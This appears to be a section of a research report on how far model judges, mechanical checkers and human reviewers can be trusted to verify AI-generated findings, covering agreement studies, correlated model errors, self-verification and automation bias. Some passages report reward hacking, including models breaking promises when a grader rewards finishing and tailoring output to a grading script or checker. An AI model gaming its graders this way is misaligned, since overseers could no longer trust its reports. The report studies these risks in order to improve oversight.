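*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on whether seeing AI suggestions changes how people tag text. In it, 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. In the main comparison, people working unaided chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had suggested. Workers who could see the suggestions chose 81% to 87% of them.

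GPT-4's tags were the same in both cases, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 against the unaided human tags to 0.79 against the assisted ones. The human raters also looked more reliable, because all five agreed on 38% of the suggested tags when the interface highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% when unaided. Anchoring can therefore remove the disagreement among reviewers that would normally serve as a warning. The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

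Some of the increase may be correction, because a suggestion can remind people of a tag they overlooked. The experiment had no answer key, so its results can't be used to distinguish correction from deference to the model. Either way, the assisted figure doesn't show how often people would have reached the model's answer on their own.

A model's labels can sway experts too, although crowdworkers on a subjective task may be unusually easy to sway. In an older and much smaller study, *The LLM Effect* (2024), Choi, Akter and colleagues asked four policy experts to assign topics to interview transcripts. Working alone, the experts assigned 44% of the topics that GPT-4 had assigned. When they started from GPT-4's labels and corrected them, they kept 71% and worked more than twice as fast. The problem is older than language models. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found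 that people who corrected a grammar parser's output produced worse annotations than people who worked without it.

Hiding the model's verdicts from human reviewers can greatly change the result. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) used a model to judge whether later papers had fulfilled predictions about research. In a follow-up, eight annotators who could not see the judge's verdicts confirmed only 46% of its positive ones, a large change from an earlier study in which the raters had reconciled their labels. The annotators also labeled pairs that the judge had rejected, and these labels showed that the judge had found only about 4% of the matches they would have accepted. However, the annotators barely agreed with each other (alpha was 0.14), and their instructions were much briefer than the judge's, so their labels are a weak standard too.

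*RITE* (2026), a test of how AI shopping agents cope with faulty tools, has a better design. Three people labeled each case without seeing the automatic verdict. After the system locked their labels, they saw the verdict and its reasons and said whether they agreed. The paper treats the blind labels as the main evidence and the later answers as a supplement.

Carlini and colleagues mention no blind stage when they report the 89%. Their contractors validated Claude's reports, so they may well have seen its severity rating before choosing their own. Full blinding is impossible because each report is an argument that the flaw is real and serious, but Anthropic could at least have hidden the rating.

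### When the experts disagree

Several recent studies in specialised fields find that models match experts about as well as experts match each other. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several models graded AI answers to 101 professional tasks against each item on a checklist. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support responses for how far they soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view.

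| Study | Measure | Expert with expert | Model with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* | Correlation | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Raw agreement | 58% | 68% |
| *PRBench* | Kappa | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Kappa | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.72 (with the experts' average) |

These results are good evidence that a model's verdicts are not outliers among expert opinions, but whether that is enough depends on how good those opinions are. Two people guessing between two reports would agree about half the time, so 58% agreement between experts is an easy standard for a model to match. On endorsement, the two experts in *What Users Cannot See* had a kappa of 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64), and a model could match that level of agreement and still be nearly useless.

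Measured agreement also depends on what the model is compared with. *What Users Cannot See* warns that averaging two experts' ratings removes some of their individual noise, so a model can agree with the average more than the experts agree with each other, even if it is no better than either of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found 13 studies that reported raw agreement between model judges and medical experts, with a median of 83%. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, so a figure like "83% agreement with experts" is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison it uses.

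*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows the same problem among human experts. Three experts answered 336 multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. At least two of them agreed on 92% of the questions, but alpha was only 0.34. The 92% figure is weak evidence of consensus because at least two of three people will always agree on a question with two possible answers.

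The results were less favourable in one legal study. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared models with a legal expert on whether extracts from human-rights judgments adequately explained a predicted outcome. Agreement was mostly no better than fair, with kappas between 0.2 and 0.4. Even those figures are unreliable, because the study used only 30 documents and the intervals were wide.

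More basically, a model can agree with experts as often as they agree with each other and still make different kinds of errors. Suppose two experts are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and err independently, so they agree on 82%. Now suppose a model is right on everything except one kind of flaw, which makes up a tenth of the items and which it always gets wrong. It also agrees with each expert on 82% of items. A second expert would catch most of the first expert's mistakes, but a second run of the model would repeat the model's mistakes. An organisation that handed review over to this model would therefore miss every flaw of that kind.

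### What an overall score hides

In the invented severity table, the model matched the expert on 159 of the 170 reports that the expert rated high, or 94%. It matched on 19 of the 30 that the expert rated lower, or 63%, and with so few reports the interval around that figure runs from about 46% to 78%. The overall 89% mostly reflects how the model handles the common class. If mistakes on the rare class are also more serious, the study's estimate is least precise where accuracy matters most.

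The direction of the errors also matters, and raw agreement doesn't show it. Agreement would be 89% whether those 22 disagreements were all overratings, which waste reviewers' time, or all serious flaws that the model rated as minor.

Averages over several criteria have the same weakness. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra matched the experts as closely as they matched each other on every criterion except soundness. Of the six criteria, soundness is arguably the closest to what a checker of findings must judge, which is whether a claim holds up. The experts also agreed with each other least on soundness, so the model's weaker match may be partly because soundness is hard to judge.

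An agreement score can also depend on which humans the model is compared with. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two model judges with experts and crowdworkers on the quality of summaries. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, Google's Gemma 3 had an alpha of 0.65 with the experts, while the crowdworkers' alpha with the experts was −0.35, worse than chance. Someone who validated the model against the crowdworkers would have rejected a fairly good judge. But on fluency, both models' agreement with the experts was also worse than chance, so agreement on one criterion does not guarantee agreement on another.

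The contractors who agreed with Claude on vulnerability reports were security experts, but the maintainers who later gave lower ratings knew how people use the software. An agreement study should include people with that knowledge, even if they are harder to recruit.

### The alternative annotator test

Most studies leave readers to decide whether a kappa of 0.6 is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. The procedure needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items they labeled.

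The test sets one annotator aside and compares how well that person and the model represent the other annotators. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have labeled 100 reports, and Ana is set aside. For each report, the test scores how well the model's label matches Ben's and Carla's, and how well Ana's label does. It then calculates the share of reports on which the model does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the model, with ties counted in both.

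Because a model is cheaper than a person, the model gets an allowance, written ε. The test asks whether

model's share > Ana's share − ε

by more than chance could explain. If Ana does at least as well on 90% of reports and the model on 80%, the model is 10 points behind, but with ε = 0.2 it can still win the comparison. The procedure repeats this for Ben and Carla, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

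Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. With simple prompts, the models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset tested. The type of annotator seems to matter a great deal. Models passed in 2 of 18 combinations on the three datasets that experts labeled, compared with 23 of 38 on those that crowdworkers or trained non-experts labeled. The tasks also differed, so expertise may not be the whole explanation. Adding examples to the prompt helped some models pass on one of the expert datasets.

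Results also varied within a task. All the models tested on skin lesions passed for colour-related features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, a difference that a single verdict for all lesion images would have hidden.

These models are now old, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current ones. The test's weaknesses matter more. Its result depends heavily on ε. Above 0.3, almost every model passed on almost every dataset, and below 0.05, almost every model failed. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more. These values make sense for labeling research data, but in medicine or security they give the model the most leeway where mistakes may do the most harm, though researchers can justify a stricter value.

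Skewed data can also make the test misleading. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, so a model that always gave the top score would pass. Calderon and colleagues propose correcting this by giving rare labels more weight. They also warn that anyone can make a model look good by choosing weak annotators, and ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree.

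*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from an overlapping group of researchers, works even if different people labeled different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if the increase in disagreement reliably stays within 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56.

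Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 when each used its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one method. Success depended mainly on the task, and no model passed on persuasiveness or hate speech under the standard prompt.

One dataset of everyday images also had an answer key, so it was possible to check whether agreement with humans tracked accuracy, which agreement studies can rarely do. The average human labeled 94% of the images correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So agreement can be a good guide to accuracy, at least when the humans are nearly always right.

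The test is a worse guide when human reviewers disagree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once alpha, a measure of agreement among the human reviewers, fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. A model that followed the majority could also pass while ignoring a minority, and that minority might be the few reviewers who know the system.

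Both tests assess whether a model could replace one member of a panel of human reviewers. An organisation short of reviewers usually has only one person checking each finding, so handing that work to a model leaves no human check. Passing either test is weaker support for doing this than for replacing one panel member, because no other reviewers remain to outvote the model's mistakes.

### What would support a handover

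An agreement study can justify more than the existing ones do if its designers plan it around the decision it will inform. For a vulnerability programme, they would sample at random from all the findings the model might check alone, including those it rated minor or would discard. They could add extra findings from rare classes if they adjusted the overall figures to account for them.

At least two reviewers would then rate each finding independently, without seeing the model's verdict or severity rating, and lock their answers before any discussion. The expert-labeling workflow in *Thomson* (2026) also puts independent rating before discussion, and the experts revisit only selected cases afterwards. Some of the reviewers should be maintainers or others who know how people use the software.

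The study should include a table of results for every severity grade and type of flaw, with uncertainty intervals. If the model matches reviewers on memory errors but not on missing permission checks, the organisation could let the model review memory errors and keep people on the rest. If a class has too few cases to measure agreement, the study is no reason to stop reviewing it.

Finally, the designers need an outcome that doesn't depend on the same reviewers' opinions. This could be whether a working exploit later confirmed the flaw, whether the maintainer fixed it as a security problem, or whether attackers used it. Such outcomes take time to appear, and they are incomplete because a flaw that nobody exploited may still have been dangerous. But they can show who was right when the model and the reviewers disagreed, and they can reveal mistakes that both made.

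## Tests of model checkers: shared errors and mechanical checks

A model checker adds little if it shares the finder's blind spots. This is hard to rule out because the two were probably trained on much of the same text by similar methods, and they may be the same model with different instructions.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose 10% of a finder's findings are false, and a checker gives the wrong verdict on 20% of them all, either by passing a false finding or by rejecting a real one. If the checker's errors are independent of the finder's, it passes 20% of the false findings, so 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all findings are false and pass the check.

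If the errors are related, the calculation needs a second term. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same claims:

share false and passed = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ is the finder's error rate, *p*₂ is the checker's overall error rate, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to fall on the same findings. Gorbett and colleagues count only errors on false claims, but the formula holds for any two error events. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%.

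For 1,000 findings, the results look like this:

| | No checker | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, passed | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| False, rejected | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Real, passed | 900 | 720 | 780 |
| Real, rejected | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| Precision of what passes | 90% | 97.3% | 90.7% |

The checker is right on 80% of findings in both of the last two columns. But when its errors are correlated with the finder's, it discards 120 real findings to remove 20 false ones, and precision hardly changes. Most organisations would be better off without such a checker. A correlation of 0.5 is high for these error rates, but the maximum is 0.67, at which the checker would pass every false finding.

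This works only if the 20% is the checker's overall error rate. If a team had measured that the checker passes 20% of this finder's false findings, 2% would be right whatever the correlation, because the measurement would already include any errors the two share. That is the rate to measure. If a team instead takes the checker's error rate from a public benchmark or from planted errors and multiplies it by the finder's, it assumes the two models' errors are independent without testing that.

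### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both miss a multiple-choice question, they pick the same wrong answer more often than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. They examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time, while picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

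Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option often seems more plausible than the others to people as well as models. But a checker that picks the same wrong option as the finder still won't catch the error.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models. Using models from two companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

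They also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and the overstatement was larger for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A checker weaker than its finder may therefore discard the findings that only the finder could make, which are the most valuable ones.

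Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to review in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Without an answer key, nine judge models marked 39 models' free-text answers to hard exam questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for Llama).

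The pattern extended beyond models of the same family. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that different developers' models made more similar mistakes as they became more accurate. If that trend has continued, newer checkers are more accurate but less independent.

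The models in both studies are now old. More recent ones do not look much more independent in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which covers nine judges from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where *k* is the number of judges:

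effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent votes. The best single judge did about as well as the majority of all nine. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but if their errors had been independent, they would almost never have all been wrong together. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, although some of the sentences were ambiguous enough to divide people too.

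Even pairwise correlations can make a panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that they all failed together on open-ended problems 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations predicted. On multiple-choice versions of some of the same science questions, at least one model was nearly always right, perhaps because in a large enough group one model will guess correctly. A vulnerability report is open-ended work, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often every available checker would miss the same fault.

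### Can a model check its own work?

The most convenient checker is the finder itself, run a second time. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured *verifier gain*, which is the precision of the answers that pass the check minus the precision before the check. In the table above, the gain is 7.3 percentage points when errors are unrelated and 0.7 points when they are correlated.

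Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking answers from another model in the same family, and most from checking answers from a different family. Stronger models were no better at checking their own answers, and were more likely than weaker ones to accept a wrong answer that they or a model in the same family had written.

This has at least two explanations. One is that models may accept reasoning that resembles their own. Lu and colleagues found that checkers passed more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Another is that newer reasoning models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from two older model families. When such a model's answer is wrong, a second check partly repeats the one that missed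 the error.

Checking helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics, where an answer can be much easier to verify than to find. It helped less with questions of fact, because a model that lacks the information to answer a question also lacks the information to check the answer. Judging whether a missing permission check endangers anyone is probably closer to a question of fact, since it depends on how people use the software.

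Much of the evidence that models favour their own output can be explained by their uncertainty about hard questions. In a typical experiment, a model is asked to pick the better of two answers, one of which is its own, and it picks its own too often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated four such studies with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges often chose the other model's wrong answer about as readily as their own. On average, uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference, although a real bias remained in some models.

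This affects which remedy would work more than how large the risk is. Hiding who wrote a finding would remove favouritism, but it would not help a checker that cannot solve the problem it is checking.

Models can also be less accurate when they check work in the same conversation where it was written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write fixes for software bugs and rate whether the fixes were correct, then ran tests to see which worked. They scored the ratings on a scale where 1 means every working fix got a higher rating than every broken one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ratings given in a new conversation scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the fix appeared as the model's own previous message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

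The model was more lenient when the code appeared in the conversation as its own work. Telling the model that it had written the code did not by itself have this effect. A team that tests its checker on ready-made examples would miss this problem and overestimate how well the checker works in use.

### A fresh session or another company's model

A new session takes almost no effort to start, so there is little reason not to use one for review. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review in a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the session that produced the work. The fresh session's advantage over a single review in the original session did not hold up across repeated runs.

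Song (2026) continued that work with other companies' models in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone were not significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was also different from Claude but did no better. The study is small, and Song had to drop one set of results because nobody could confirm that it was unedited model output. Even the best pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so these results are a poor basis for removing the human reader.

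Gorbett and colleagues better separate the effect of differences between models from the effect of accuracy. They tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. To compare families, they used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

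This happens because correlation affects only the second term of the formula, while the error rates affect both. With the finder from the earlier example, a checker that errs on 20% of findings, and a correlation of 0.36, 6.3% of all findings are false but still pass. If the team switches to a less similar checker, with a correlation of 0.26 but a 30% error rate, that share rises to 6.6% because the loss of accuracy outweighs the lower correlation.

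Individual pairs varied far more than the family averages, with both models accepting from 0.5% to 29% of false claims, so a team has to test the pair it plans to use. This normally requires human labels, but Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial test that doesn't. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". One of the two must be false, so if both models accept both claims, they have shared an error.

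On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was typically false, and this test could prove that 2% to 11% was false without any labels. It can't detect when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. The test can therefore justify keeping a checker out of unsupervised review, but it can't show that a checker is reliable enough for it.

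### When the finder has trained against the checker

Developers often use a checker's verdicts to train the finder, rewarding findings that pass. This can improve the finder while making the checker less useful. Suppose the finder produces 100 false findings, and the checker catches 80. Training then removes nine-tenths of the kinds the checker catches and none of the kinds it misses. Of the 28 false findings left, the unchanged checker catches 8, so its catch rate has dropped from 80% to 29%.

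No harm has been done so far, because the same 20 false findings get through as before. Harm begins if the organisation still relies on the old 80% figure, or if the finder learns to produce more of the false findings that the checker accepts.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to worry about the second possibility. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained copies of each version on invented documents about the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's output in training. One set of documents indicated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it could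 either keep an explicit promise or break it to finish.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. During training, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues did not train a finder against a checker, and released models go through safety training that these versions lacked. But a finder with the same tendency would tailor its reports to what the checker accepts, whether or not they are true. An organisation can guard against this by keeping one checker out of training and testing it on the trained finder's current output. If that checker shares blind spots with the one used in training, it may also accept the false reports that the finder has learned to produce.

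Software tests are open to the same abuse when they cover only part of what people want. Højmark and colleagues highlight an example in which a model added unrelated text processing to its code because a grading script checked for it.

### What a memory-error detector confirms

Mechanical checks avoid shared errors because no model gives the verdict. A common one for software crashes is AddressSanitizer, which adds a test before each read or write of a program's memory. It marks freed blocks of memory, and the space around blocks still in use, as off limits. If an input makes the program touch one of these areas, the tool stops the program and reports where it happened. Another engineer can usually rerun the input and see the same error.

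Carlini and colleagues credit this tool for the fact that all 112 Firefox reports were real. After several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, they had not seen a false positive either.

The tool can confirm that an error exists but not how serious it is, as one of the FFmpeg flaws shows. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice". An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one of them has that number. The program then treats an empty position as a neighbouring part of the picture, writes outside its memory and crashes. The error is certain, and human reviewers and automated testing had missed it for 16 years. But Carlini and colleagues judged that it was not critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes and would be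 hard to turn into a working attack.

The mechanical check was right about all 112 Firefox reports, but by Anthropic's account the work uncovered only 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. That is about one vulnerability for every five reports, so an organisation that treated every confirmed report as a security flaw would have been wrong most of the time.

Judging the rest requires working out whether an attacker could supply the input in normal use and what the attacker would gain. The detector had already established whether a memory error was real, so the copy of Mythos that screened Anthropic's bug reports mainly helped judge whether the bug mattered. On that question, it was most likely to share the finder's misjudgments. The inflated severity ratings in the later programme are consistent with shared misjudgments but don't prove them.

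An organisation can't use the detector's silence to discard findings, because that would also remove the logic flaws that never cause a crash.

### What a proof checker confirms

A proof checker can verify much more. In Lean, the one most mathematicians use, an author writes both a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the *kernel*, then checks that each step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, the basic assumptions of mathematics. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

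In August 2026, Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines long, far more than a reviewer could read. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* that Lean checked the proof using only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the proof contains no placeholders for unproved steps.

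The second example is larger, and in it the mechanical check was stricter than decades of expert reading. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, and the original proof that mathematicians had listed them all takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) recounts that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of the proof with 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that this work exposed a problem in one of the published arguments, which they avoided by taking another route.

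Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author claims. Suppose someone adds the condition that *n* is less than 2 to Fermat's Last Theorem, which already requires *n* to be greater than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the altered theorem is trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. This error is easy to notice in a short statement, but a similar one inside a definition can be missed.

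Anthropic dealt with this by using a program to confirm that its theorem matched the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. This works well for that theorem because the statement is short, uses only basic arithmetic and was already public. The classification is harder to state because it places every finite simple group either among 26 exceptions or in one of several families, some of which have long definitions. If one definition were too broad, it could include groups that the proof was supposed to rule out. A mathematician has to read those definitions, though not the millions of lines that follow from them.

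New theorems often have no trusted statement to compare with. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before it counts as evidence. It adds that nobody has yet run these tests systematically on the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since failed because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean is good at catching.

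Xena also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let it accept an invalid proof. Such bugs are a small risk with honest authors, but a bigger one with a model trained on whether Lean accepts its proofs, because the model may have found by chance a bug that gets invalid proofs accepted. Checking important proofs with a second, separately written checker would reduce that risk.

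### What can be handed over

A mechanical check is enough for an organisation to stop asking people whether a reported memory error happens or whether a formal proof is valid. The organisation has to run the check itself, on the real software and outside the finder's control. For the first Firefox flaw, an Anthropic researcher reproduced the error on a separate machine with the latest version of the browser. Testing the browser itself matters because a crash that occurs only in a test program the finder wrote may be impossible in Firefox.

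Mechanical checks can also replace some human review of fixes, though they are less conclusive here. A team can rerun the input that caused the crash and then run the project's tests to see whether anything else has broken. Anthropic treats passing both as the minimum for a plausible fix and still advises maintainers to review the fix as they would any outsider's code. These checks can't show whether the fix removed the underlying fault or only blocked one way of reaching it.

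Severity, relevance and the meaning of a formal statement still have to be judged by people, or by a model checker whose errors have been measured on the same finder's output. This limits how much time mechanical checks save. In Gan's formula, mechanical checks settle a share of findings, but a confirmed crash that still needs a severity rating isn't settled. Suppose 1,000 findings arrive in a week, each takes half an hour to review, and reviewers have 200 hours. They can review 400. If a detector confirms every crash and saves ten minutes on each finding, they can review 600. The other 400 are real bugs of unknown importance, and an organisation that reports them directly should tell the recipients that the bugs are confirmed but their importance hasn't been assessed.

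## Experiments on human reviewers who check machine output

Since the 1990s, at first in simulated aircraft cockpits, psychologists have tested whether a person checking a machine's output will catch most of its mistakes, as organisations that use human reviewers usually assume. They found two common ways that reviewers fail. *Automation complacency* means that people check a machine's output less once they have come to rely on it. *Automation bias* means that people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it did not flag.

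Researchers mostly treated complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Most reviewers who have a queue to clear and reports to write are in that position.

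### The simulated cockpit

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

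Over 100 events, the aid failed to flag six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the instruments showed they were wrong. Only one student followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

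The aid still helped overall, as the average number of correct responses shows:

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 (47%) | 11.8 (99%) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On the 12 events where the aid failed, students who used it did far worse than students who worked without it. Human checks are meant to catch these failures. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would miss this result and conclude that people and the aid work well together.

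The students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right 94% of the time, so excessive trust does not explain their deference to it well. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers' misjudgments of an AI's ability affect their effort, but these students deferred to their aid despite underrating it. Telling reviewers that the machine makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

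Pilots made errors similar to those of students working for course credit, who may care less than professionals. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other fire indicators. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

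Formal accountability may not help much either. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made pilots formally accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, double-checked more and made fewer errors, but perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared, so a reviewer's assurance that they checked a finding is weak evidence that they did.

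### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if no machine is advising them. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a larger data set, from a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

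*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target (their *criterion* shifted by 1.8 standard deviations), but their *sensitivity*, or ability to tell targets from everything else, did not reliably change. Radiologists and airport screeners were not significantly less affected than novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

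Demanding more evidence for rare targets is partly reasonable. In signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, an ideal observer reports a target only if the evidence favours "target" over "no target" by a factor of more than

(1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where *p* is the share of items that contain a target. If both errors cost the same, the factor is 1 when half of the items contain a target and 99 when 1% do. Under the usual textbook assumptions, an ideal observer who missed 7% of targets in the first case would miss about half of them in the second. People who miss 30% are not careless by that standard. The problem is that a missed weapon costs far more than a second look at a bag, and people's criterion seems to follow how often targets appear more than how much a miss would cost.

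Inattention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

For someone who checks machine findings, the target is the machine's mistake, and a better finder makes its mistakes rarer. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 findings and miss false ones at the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured:

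| | Precision of 50% | Precision of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| False findings | 500 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 7% | 30% |
| False findings that get through | 35 | 3 |
| Findings read for each false one caught | about 2 | about 143 |

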